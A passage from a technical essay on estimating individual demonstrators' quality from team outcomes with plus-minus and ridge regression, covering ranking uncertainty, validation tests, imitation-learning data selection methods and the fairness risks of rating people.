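The same calculation works for two demonstrators. Suppose their ratings are 2 points apart and the standard error of the difference is 1.54, as with the 500 random teams. The gap is 1.3 standard errors, so there is about a 90% chance that the order is right. If the demonstrators' true ratings are known to have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the chance is 81%.

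The standard error of a difference has to allow for the way the two errors move together:

variance of (bᵢ − bⱼ) = variance of bᵢ + variance of bⱼ − 2 × covariance

The errors in frequent teammates' ratings usually have a negative covariance, so the difference between the ratings is less certain than it would be if the errors were independent. For the two partners who have 50 trajectories together and ten each apart, each rating has a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation of the difference is 3.5, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 2.7.

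A long ranking contains many such comparisons, and it is very unlikely that all of them are right. Barrientos, Sen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inferences on uncertain ranks and orderings*, fitted an additive model to the 2009–10 NBA season and drew 10,000 sets of ratings from the posterior, the distribution of plausible ratings given the scores. In each draw, they ranked the same 20 players, who had similar, prominent roles. No order of the 20 appeared more than once, and the ranking by median rating, which most analysts would publish, never appeared. The probability that LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Kevin Durant were the top three, in any order, was 9%.

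### Why the top of the list is overrated

People reach the top of a ranking partly through skill and partly through luck, so the highest rating is usually too high. If the difference between two ratings has a standard error of 1.54, a single rating has a standard error of about 1.09. With 20 demonstrators whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest rating averages 4.3, but the demonstrator who holds it has a true rating of 3.3 on average. With 500 demonstrators, the exaggeration grows from 1 point to 1.6.

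This gets worse when some demonstrators have far fewer trajectories than others. Those with few have the noisiest least-squares ratings, so they tend to land near the top or bottom of the list, as Rondo and the surprising names in Rosenbaum's first top 20 did.

Ridge regression corrects the exaggeration on average if its prior is right. An analyst can check the ratings without relying on the prior by choosing the best demonstrators using half of the trajectories and rating them by least squares on the other half. Luck in the first half then can't raise their ratings in the second. These ratings are less precise, because halving the data raises the standard error of a rating from 1.09 to 1.54.

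The right correction also depends on what the developer wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the bias in the estimated value of the chosen option from the loss due to not choosing the best one. A developer who picks demonstrators once and keeps them needs to correct for the bias. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) constructs confidence intervals that remain valid for the apparent winner and extends them to the top k, which suits a developer who keeps several demonstrators.

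### Rank intervals and thresholds

A rank interval gives the range of places a demonstrator could plausibly hold. One way to build it is to count how many of the others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. In a pool of n,

rank lies between 1 + (number clearly better) and n − (number clearly worse)

The longer the list, the larger the gap needed to call one demonstrator clearly better than another. For a single pair chosen in advance, a gap of 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.54 is significant at the usual 95% level. For the intervals of all 20 demonstrators to be right together, the gap must be about 5.5 points. This figure comes from Tukey's method for comparing many averages, which *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) adapts to ranks. If nobody is at least 5.5 points above a certain demonstrator and four are at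 least 5.5 points below, that demonstrator's rank is somewhere from 1 to 16. Anyone whose interval includes first place could be the best.

Such wide intervals are normal. In an example from *csranks* (2024), a software package for rank intervals, the United Kingdom's interval among OECD countries in a 2018 school mathematics test runs from 7th to 23rd when that country is considered alone. When the intervals for all the countries must be correct at once, Germany's runs from 7th to 24th, while those for Mexico and Chile, near the bottom, contain only two places each.

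*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends comparing AI models using intervals around their ranks rather than their scores. But a rank on one set of tasks may not hold on another. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) therefore calculates one kind of interval for a model's rank on a known task and another to help predict its performance on future tasks. A developer who plans to use demonstrators' recordings for new kinds of work needs the second kind.

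Another option is to publish only the comparisons that the data support. Barrientos and colleagues search for a set of orderings that are probably all correct. For the 20 players, a set with an 87% probability of being entirely correct orders players only in pairs, such as James above Monta Ellis. A fuller set puts James above ten others but has only a 34% probability of being entirely correct. The players they could not separate at the 87% level had salaries ranging from $1 million to $16 million.

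Choosing training data seldom requires exact ranks. The developer usually wants to know whether a demonstrator's rating is above some cut-off, and can report the probability that it is. Here the cut-off is +1, and the ratings have already been pulled toward the prior.

| Rating | Standard deviation of the error | Probability of being above +1 |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | 77% |
| +2.5 | 1 | 93% |
| +1.5 | 1 | 69% |

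The highest-rated demonstrator is not the one most likely to pass.

To get these probabilities for a whole pool, the analyst can draw several thousand sets of ratings from the posterior, using the full table of variances and covariances, and count how often each demonstrator passes the cut-off or holds each rank. Refitting ridge regression to randomly resampled trajectories is a common alternative, but it fails for inseparable teammates because they get equal ratings in every resample, so the difference between them appears to be zero with no uncertainty.

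### Sample size in partly recorded seasons

Jacobs's reconstruction of the NBA from old broadcasts is a useful case because it is incomplete, like many collections of demonstrations. It includes 2,179 games, about 17% of those played over 12 seasons. The 95% intervals narrow slowly as the number of recorded possessions grows.

| Players | Typical 95% interval (points per 100 possessions) |
|---|---|
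| Ten most-recorded | ±2 to ±3 |
| 5,000–20,000 possessions | ±3 to ±5 |
| Under about 500 possessions | about ±5.7 |

For players in the bottom row, the interval comes almost entirely from the prior, and Jacobs says their ratings carry no information about individual quality. Only about the top 15 players have intervals that exclude zero.

Michael Jordan has 79,870 recorded possessions, but his interval is ±3.1, more than half as wide as that of a player with almost no data. If only the number of possessions mattered, it would be about eight times narrower. A likely reason is that he shared so many possessions with the same teammates.

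Jacobs also gives a table of required sample sizes, with 985 possessions for an interval of ±1.5 and 416 for ±2. These figures aren't reliable enough for planning a collection, because they contradict Jordan's own interval and don't follow from the formula Jacobs gives for them. With his stated values, that formula gives ±0.9 for a player with no possessions.

Jordan's first place is uncertain. His interval runs from +5.80 to +11.91 and overlaps Magic Johnson's, which runs from +3.61 to +10.47, although Jacobs writes that it overlaps nobody else's. If their errors are independent, the chance that Jordan was better is about 78%.

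Jacobs's penalty strength is also questionable for the seasons with the fewest recorded games. He sets λ to 5,000 times the share of a season's games he has, so λ is only 45 for a season with ten recorded games. Because the penalty shrinks along with a player's data, it removes about the same share of luck from a ten-game rating as from a full-season one. Since λ = σ²/τ², the penalty should depend on the noise and the spread of skill, not on the number of games recorded. Jacobs does warn that ratings from seasons with so few games are highly unreliable.

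Standard errors also don't account for bias in what was recorded. Utah would have won about 200 fewer games over the 12 seasons if it had won its unrecorded games at the same rate as its recorded ones. Jacobs thinks the surviving footage overrepresents important games against strong opponents. The regression adjusts for opponents, but not for players who perform differently in such games. Recordings that a company kept because they were interesting could mislead a developer in the same way.

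### Predicting held-out scores

Some tests of a set of ratings reveal more about individuals than others. The easiest and weakest test is to predict scores that the regression has not used, but failing it is serious. Sill's one-season least-squares ratings failed it, predicting scores worse than using no ratings. In *Rating Players of Counter-Strike*, the ridge ratings fitted the training data fairly well, but on new data they did not correlate significantly with the players' actual plus-minus (p = 0.57).

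Passing the test is much less informative. If two teammates always appear together, every way of dividing their joint credit predicts equally well. The test is weak even when they sometimes work apart. Suppose again that A and B are worth 6 and 0, and that they have 50 trajectories together and ten each without the other. Rating them at 3 points each leaves the joint predictions unchanged and makes the other 20 wrong by 3 points. If luck in a score has a standard deviation of 10, this mistake makes A and B look equally good but raises the overall prediction error only from 10 to 10.13, or about 1%.

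Differences in accuracy between sports models are often this small. For example, Watts and colleagues added count columns for little-used players, which cut the error by 0.3%.

A held-out test is more useful when the baselines are strong. The ratings should beat a model that uses only the type of task and one that uses each member's average team score. If teams rarely change, the ratings should also beat a model that gives each team a single rating. If they don't, their accuracy may reflect only which teams are good.

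### Agreement between halves

Another test is to divide the trajectories at random into two halves, rate everyone twice and correlate the two sets of ratings. If τ is the standard deviation of true ratings and s is the standard error of a rating from half the data, the expected correlation for least-squares ratings is

r = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ = 2 and s = 1.54, the correlation r between ratings from the two halves is 0.63. Ratings from all the data are more reliable than ratings from either half, with a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), or 0.77. This is the share of the variation in the published ratings that reflects real differences between demonstrators. If τ were 1, the correlation would be 0.30 and the reliability 0.46, so more than half of the variation would be noise.

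*Comparing bottom-up and top-down ratings for individual soccer players* (Hvattum and Gelade, 2021) used a test of this kind to compare plus-minus ratings with ratings that add up a value for each of a player's actions. The plus-minus ratings were more consistent across data sets and forecast matches better. This is encouraging for team-score methods, but both results could partly reflect which clubs are strong. Footballers tend to keep the same teammates, so a player who gets too much of his club's credit in one data set may well get too much in the other.

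Ratings that agree between the two halves of the data are repeatable but may still be wrong. Ridge regression gives demonstrators that always work together equal ratings in both halves, and a demonstrator that always gets the hardest tasks gets a low rating in both. A stricter test splits the data so that each demonstrator has different partners in the two halves. Ratings that depend heavily on one partner should then differ between the halves.

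### Predicting new combinations

A stronger test is to predict the scores of lineups whose members never worked together in the training data, because those predictions depend on how the ratings divide credit between teammates. When A and B had only worked together, ridge regression gave them 2.5 points each, although A was worth 6 and B nothing. Once they work apart, A's new teams score 3.5 points more than predicted and B's score 2.5 points less. These errors differ by 6 points, and with 50 new trajectories for each demonstrator, that difference has a standard error of 2, so the test would very likely reveal the mistake.

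The *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* test on new NBA lineups is an example, but its reported 5% reduction in error looks too large. A reduction that large would mean the ratings explained nearly 10% of the variance in points per possession. Most possessions end in zero, two or three points, with a standard deviation of over 1 point, so the predictions for new lineups would need a standard deviation of more than 30 points per 100 possessions. In the paper, the gap between the league's best and worst offences is only about 13 points per 100 possessions. Summed player ratings may still predict better than the league average, but the size of the reported improvement is not a good guide to what such ratings can achieve.

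A developer can create this test by removing every trajectory that certain pairs of demonstrators shared and predicting those scores from the rest. Random pairs are best, because coaches and managers often try new lineups for a reason, such as an injury. A failure may mean that the regression divided credit wrongly or that contributions aren't additive. In either case, the ratings are unsafe for building new teams.

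### Recovering known quality

None of these tests compares a rating with the truth. A simulation can:

1. Keep the real record of who worked with whom.
2. Give every demonstrator an invented true rating.
3. Generate team scores from those ratings, with realistic luck.
4. Run the whole rating method, including the choice of λ.
5. Compare the results with the invented ratings, and repeat several hundred times.

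Barrientos and colleagues did this with real NBA lineups and 600 simulated data sets. When players' true abilities were very similar, two of their three priors often led to false claims about who was better. With the third, which shrank ratings most, claims stayed accurate because there were fewer of them. Doubling the number of stretches of play allowed more claims and reduced errors.

This simulation shows directly whether the lineups and the method can recover a ranking, even for inseparable teammates, but the result depends on the analyst's assumptions. If simulated team scores are always the sum of individual contributions, success doesn't show that the method works for real teams whose scores aren't. It is therefore worth repeating the simulation with strong pair effects, and with a few outstanding demonstrators among many similar ones.

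With AI demonstrators, the developer can also create known differences in real teams. If the same agent is entered under two names and both are assigned at random, the two ratings should differ by less than two standard errors about 95% of the time. A deliberately weakened copy should rank below the original. The agents that Franzmeyer and colleagues saved at different stages of training could be used the same way, if the later versions really play better.

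### A procedure, and when to stop

A developer with existing recordings can combine the tests as follows.

1. Check which demonstrators the lineups can separate, and give inseparable ones a joint rating.
2. Set aside the most recent fifth of the trajectories. Keep all attempts at the same task on one side of the split.
3. From the rest, choose some pairs at random whose members also have other partners, and set aside every trajectory those pairs shared.
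4. Choose λ by cross-validation on what remains, fit the ratings, and predict both sets. The recent set tests whether the ratings hold over time, and the pairs test whether they hold in new combinations.
5. Split the remaining trajectories into halves with different partners as far as possible, and compare the two sets of ratings.
6. Simulate known ratings on the real lineups.
7. If the ratings pass, refit them on all the data and report rank intervals or threshold probabilities, along with λ.

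No individual ranking should be published if the ratings fail to beat the task-only baseline on recent trajectories, or if they fail to predict the new pairs better than that baseline when there are enough pairs to tell. The same applies if the correlation between the halves is near zero, or if the 95% intervals in a simulation contain the true ratings much less than 95% of the time, because the published uncertainty would then be wrong too.

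Even if the ratings pass, the developer should not publish an order when most rank intervals cover most of the list or when small changes in λ change the order. The developer may still be able to name a few demonstrators who are very likely above or below a cut-off and call the rest undecided.

Recognizing the names at the top of a ranking is no substitute for these tests. Ilardi was encouraged that his top ten players were all All-Stars, but demonstrators rarely have reputations to check against. Zhou and Guan advise matching the evidence to the claim. A summary of past results may need only the early tests, while a ranking meant for choosing new teams should also predict how new combinations perform.

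## Using the ratings to choose what to imitate

The simplest way to use the ratings in training is to copy the demonstrators above a cut-off and ignore the rest. Franzmeyer and colleagues do this with Exchange Values and call the method EV2BC. It makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ wₙ Σ log π(a | o)

The outer sum runs over demonstrators n, and the inner sum runs over n's recorded observations and actions. The weight wₙ is 1 if n's Exchange Value is above the cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. A good cook's actions stay in the training data even when a bad partner ruined the result, and the bad partner's actions are excluded even when the team did well.

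### EV2BC against cloning everyone and cloning good teams

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared EV2BC with cloning everyone and with outcome filtering, which clones every member of the high-scoring teams. They kept the top half of individuals (for EV2BC) or trajectories (for outcome filtering) in Overcooked, and the top third in StarCraft. They then tested each learned policy by filling a new team with copies of it and recording the team's score.

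The StarCraft demonstrators were agents saved at different stages of training. In Overcooked, the simulated cooks worked in two kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. In one version of the data, a quarter of them were adversaries who did things like block the counter. The Overcooked data also included anonymized recordings of human cooks. The table gives mean scores over five runs, with standard deviations.

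| Setting | Everyone | Good teams | Good individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z battle | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 2.4 | 17.4 ± 1.6 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z battle | 13.1 ± 2.0 | 16.6 ± 1.9 | 20.3 ± 2.4 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z battle | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.9 |
| Cramped Room, 25% adversaries | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 64.8 ± 7.6 | 104.2 ± 10.3 |
| Cramped Room, humans | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 170.9 ± 6.8 |
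| Coordination Ring, 25% adversaries | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 14.6 ± 2.5 | 12.4 ± 2.7 |
| Coordination Ring, humans | 104.9 ± 12.4 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |

Choosing individuals rather than teams helped most in Cramped Room with adversaries, where the lead was about seven standard errors. The lead was less than two standard errors with human cooks in the same kitchen, and about 1.5 in the 2s3z battle.

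In Coordination Ring with adversaries, choosing good teams did better, 14.6 to 12.4. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so it may be chance, but it also has a plausible explanation. Teams in that dataset averaged only 3 points, compared with 17 in Cramped Room. When nearly every team fails, we learn little about either cook from a low score, while a rare high score suggests that both did something right.

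None of these experiments used a lineup regression. The StarCraft and human recordings were fully anonymized, so the selection relied on clustering by behaviour. Apart from the human cooks, all the demonstrators were simulated, often with large differences in skill built in. The results support copying good individuals when a developer can identify them, but they don't test whether plus-minus ratings identify them well enough.

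In StarCraft, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that EV2BC worked much better if they first discarded the low-scoring trajectories, so the 17.4 comes from selecting trajectories by team score and agents by individual rating. They suspect that some agents in failed trajectories blocked any progress, leaving their teammates little chance to show useful behaviour.

### Judging demonstrators by behaviour alone

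A developer can also estimate expertise without any scores. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that a weaker demonstrator is a more random version of an ideal one. With K possible actions, a demonstrator with expertise ρ chooses action a with probability

ρ π*(a | o) + (1 − ρ)/K

where π* is the ideal policy. At ρ = 1 the demonstrator follows π* exactly, and at ρ = 0 every action is equally likely. Training looks for the π* and the expertise levels that together make the recorded actions most probable.

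In a simulated maze with moving obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, the learned policy scored 0.91, while a policy cloned from all ten demonstrators scored 0.18. In chess endgames played by humans, the players' estimated expertise rose with their official ratings across five groups.

This approach can distinguish between teammates who always work together, because it uses each person's actions. But it gives higher ratings to demonstrators who act like the others, whether or not the shared behaviour helps the team. It would probably give a few consistent saboteurs a low rating, because their actions differ from everyone else's. If most demonstrators had the same bad habit, though, the approach would treat that habit as a sign of expertise.

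Lei, Lee and colleagues, in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, object that randomness can be good play. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the only strategy an opponent can't exploit. They instead group trajectories by strategy and estimate how large each strategy's losses are, using rewards for only 5% of the data. Training Beliaev and colleagues' method on the trajectories selected this way raised its worst result against the recorded opponents from −0.41 to 0.49 in poker, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 in Connect Four. These are two-player competitive games, so their estimate can't divide credit between teammates.

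Two newer methods filter demonstrations by robots working alone. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by their movements. Policies trained on the higher-ranked demonstrations beat those trained on all of them and came close to those trained on an ideal selection. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it. A classifier then learns from those runs which situations tend to lead to success, and the method keeps a demonstration if its average predicted chance of success is high enough. In a team, a partner's mistakes would also lower that prediction, so the method would need to correct for teammates.

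### Labelling whole teams

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *MisoDICE*, address recordings of teams that have no scores at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs.
2. Train a model of rewards on those judgments and use it to rank all the trajectories.
3. Treat the top trajectories as expert data, but keep the rest for training too.
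4. Learn a weight for each moment of play, which is higher when the team's joint actions look more like the expert data, and clone every member's action with that weight.

The weights can change during a trajectory, so a team's good moments can count more than its bad ones. But all members share one weight at any given moment, so an action by a member who contributed little counts as much as one by a teammate who contributed a lot. The test data mixed 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones, so the test didn't specifically cover a strong team with one weak member.

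MisoDICE had the highest average score, or tied for it, in all 19 StarCraft tasks that Bui and colleagues report. Among their simpler baselines, cloning with equal weight on the selected trajectories and the full dataset beat cloning only the selected ones in 16 of the 19 tasks. This suggests that discarding the trajectories below the cut-off often wastes useful data.

If the team members are AI agents that can still be run, their actions can be credited individually. Chen and colleagues used their message replays to train a team of two agents. The team did better than the stronger of their baselines, and its training used 37% fewer tokens than training with another common method. *COSAC* reports a similar benefit for four small language models answering science questions. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the final reward was 0.91 with individual credit and 0.84 with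 a baseline method. These methods improve the agents themselves, so they are an alternative to choosing whom to copy.

### A cut-off or weights

EV2BC's weights are all 0 or 1, but they could also rise smoothly with the rating, for example as

wₙ = exp(ratingₙ / T)

A smaller T concentrates the weight on the highest-rated demonstrators. The table shows several rules applied to A, B, C and D, whose true values are 16, 10, 10 and 7, assuming each has the same number of recordings. The effective number of demonstrators, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the actual number when the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

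| Rule | Mean value of the copied behaviour | Effective number of demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everyone | 10.8 | 4 |
| Drop D | 12.0 | 3 |
| Weights with T = 9 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Weights with T = 3 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Copy only A | 16.0 | 1 |

Mild weights give about the same average quality as dropping D while using more of the data. They also give similar weight to two demonstrators who land just either side of the cut-off by luck. But steep weights give too much weight to demonstrators whose high ratings are partly luck. If a rating is two points too high, the weight is 25% too large with T = 9 and 95% too large with T = 3. Capping the weights limits this problem. Another option is to weight each demonstrator by the probability that they are above the cut-off, which gives less weight to a high but uncertain rating.

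A third approach keeps all the data and labels its quality. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each robot demonstration's instruction, then asked the trained model for quality 5. They compared this with weighting the demonstrations and with dropping the lower-quality half, using 5,000 demonstrations and three robot-control models. They based the quality scores on how steadily each demonstration made progress.

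No method was best for all three models. Tagging did best on average for one model, while filtering beat tagging in every matched comparison for another. The gains also varied between training runs. One version of tagging beat plain cloning in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. A developer who can test the trained policy should therefore try more than one method.

### How strict to be

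A high cut-off removes bad behaviour but leaves less to learn from. Beliaev and colleagues give results for ordinary behaviour cloning on the nut-and-rod task that Guo and colleagues also used. Six people in three skill groups recorded the demonstrations, 100 from each group.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best group only | 66% |
| Best and worst groups | 73% |
| All three groups | 78% |

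A developer who copied only the best group would have lost 12 percentage points. Even the worst group's demonstrations were useful additions.

Guo and colleagues measured this with recordings by some of the same people. Adding 40 demonstrations from the worst group to 40 from the best helped about as much as adding 18 more from the best. Each demonstration from the worst group was therefore worth a little under half as much as one from the best.

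The decision is different if the developer has not yet paid for the recordings. The worst group's demonstrations took 1.93 times as long to record, and 1.55 times as many were needed to match the best group's. Replacing the best group with the worst would therefore take about three times as many hours, and would save money only if the worst group's hourly pay was less than a third of the best group's. If the developer already had 40 demonstrations from the best group and wanted to add 40 from the worst, the worst group's hourly pay would have to be below about a quarter of the best group's. These calculations use the task's 25-second limit and ignore all costs except pay for recording time.

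So it often makes sense to keep mediocre recordings that already exist but be selective about buying more. This doesn't apply to recordings of harmful behaviour, as the adversaries in Cramped Room show. Lei and colleagues found that results generally improved as they tightened their filter until it kept 10% of the data, but often got worse at 5%. Bui and colleagues got their best results when they treated about 200 of 1,200 trajectories as expert data, which matched the true number of expert trajectories. The right cut-off depends on how much of the data is bad, so it can't be a fixed percentile.

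### When only one style passes

A strict cut-off may leave only demonstrators who work in much the same way. This can make learning easier, because two good ways of doing a task can be hard to combine: the learner sees different actions in the same situation. Guo and colleagues found that, with 40 demonstrations in total, policies copying a single experienced operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy copying two experienced operators equally.

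But a cut-off can remove the only demonstrator who knows how to handle some situations. Beliaev and colleagues simulated three demonstrators, each an expert in one of three mazes and almost random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 across the mazes. Their method estimated expertise separately for each situation, which let it learn from all three demonstrators and score 0.70. A single rating per demonstrator would not show who was expert in which maze, and copying only the top-rated demonstrator would leave out the experts in the other two.

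Before dropping a demonstrator, a developer should check whether the remaining recordings cover the situations that demonstrator handled. If they don't, it may be better to lower the cut-off for those situations than to have no examples of them.

### A valuable teammate can be a poor model

A rating measures what a demonstrator adds to a team of other people or systems, but in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, copies of one policy fill every place on the team. These copies may not work well together, even in a game where players can swap positions. For example, if a cook is excellent at fetching ingredients but relies on a partner to deliver the soup, two copies of that cook might fetch plenty of ingredients but never deliver any soup.

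Team scores from ordinary recordings can't show how well a demonstrator would work with a copy of themselves, because no recording contains such a team. In the additive example, two copies of A should score 32, but no trajectory tests that prediction. If A is an AI system, the developer can run two copies of it together before training on its recordings. If A is a person, the developer can train a small trial policy on A's recordings and test a team of its copies. For teams with fixed roles, training a separate policy for each role on the best demonstrators in that role is safer.

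Strong performance can also be hard to learn from. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five language models on worked mathematics solutions from each of 11 stronger models. The teacher that itself scored highest, at 92.3, was not the best teacher for any of the five students. One student, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 40.7 after training on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, which itself scored 88.3, but 52.0 after training on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, which scored 82.5.

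The most useful solutions tended to contain steps that the student model gave a low probability but still ranked among its top options. A measure based on this had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. It requires only the student model and the recordings, so a developer could use it to choose between demonstrators with similar ratings.

Two other studies support this. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had been trained to give shorter answers. Using the teacher with shorter answers lowered the student's accuracy from 59.0% to 56.9%, perhaps because it skipped steps the student needed. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that making a teacher larger or training it for longer can make the student worse. The teachers in all three studies worked alone, so errors in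 dividing credit between teammates can't explain the results.

Recordings with weak partners may be especially valuable. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) had an expert control one robot at a time while its teammates followed their own half-trained policies. Across four simulated tasks, training on these recordings worked as well as or better than cloning an expert that controlled all the robots at once. Mattson and colleagues attribute the result to the teammates' mistakes, which let the expert show how to recover. Recordings of perfectly coordinated teams contain few such examples.

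Outcome filtering discards a good demonstrator's work with a failing team, which is a reason to select individuals instead. This seems to conflict with the StarCraft finding that discarding low-scoring trajectories helped. The difference may be whether the good member could still do something worth copying, such as recovering from a partner's mistake, or had to stand idle because a partner blocked the way. A developer could keep the failed trajectories of highly rated demonstrators at first, then check whether removing them improves the trained team.

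If the trained team can practise, the choice of demonstrators matters less. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a policy learned from one person's demonstrations to suggest actions during further training. Other models estimate how good each suggestion is, so the team can depart from the demonstrations when another action looks better. The team can then become better than its demonstrators, but it has to practise where failures can be tolerated.

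### When people know they are rated

People who know how the ratings work can raise their own without doing better work. For example, a weaker person can stay with a strong partner, because ridge regression gives equal ratings to two people who always work together.

People may also avoid hard tasks. Adding a column for difficulty removes this incentive only to the extent that the recorded difficulty is accurate, because someone who can see that a task recorded as easy will go badly can still turn it down. Assigning both partners and tasks at random removes these choices.

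Competition can also discourage teamwork. With random lineups, the trajectories two people share cancel out when their ratings are compared, so rivals for one place can't get ahead of each other by making their joint work succeed. A person who teaches a rival something useful could even lose the place.

Ratings based on clusters may also be unfair. When everyone has a new identifier each time, a person's rating depends largely on the results of others who behave similarly. Such a rating may be good enough for selecting training data, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone work. If behavior is related to age, disability or first language, the ratings could disadvantage some groups even though none of these traits appears in the data.

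Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against using such values to judge individuals and say that developers must take care to avoid automated discrimination. They expect existing laws to cover misuse, but those laws offer limited protection to people who don't know that anyone has rated them.

Tying pay to the ratings would strengthen all these incentives. Guo and colleagues' pay ratios come from two pairs of operators on one simulated task, so they don't provide a scale for valuing anyone else's work.

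A developer can reduce these risks by using the ratings only to select recordings and withholding the ratings from anyone who decides hiring or pay. A fixed pseudonym can replace each person's name in the data, because the regression only requires a record of which trajectories have a member in common.
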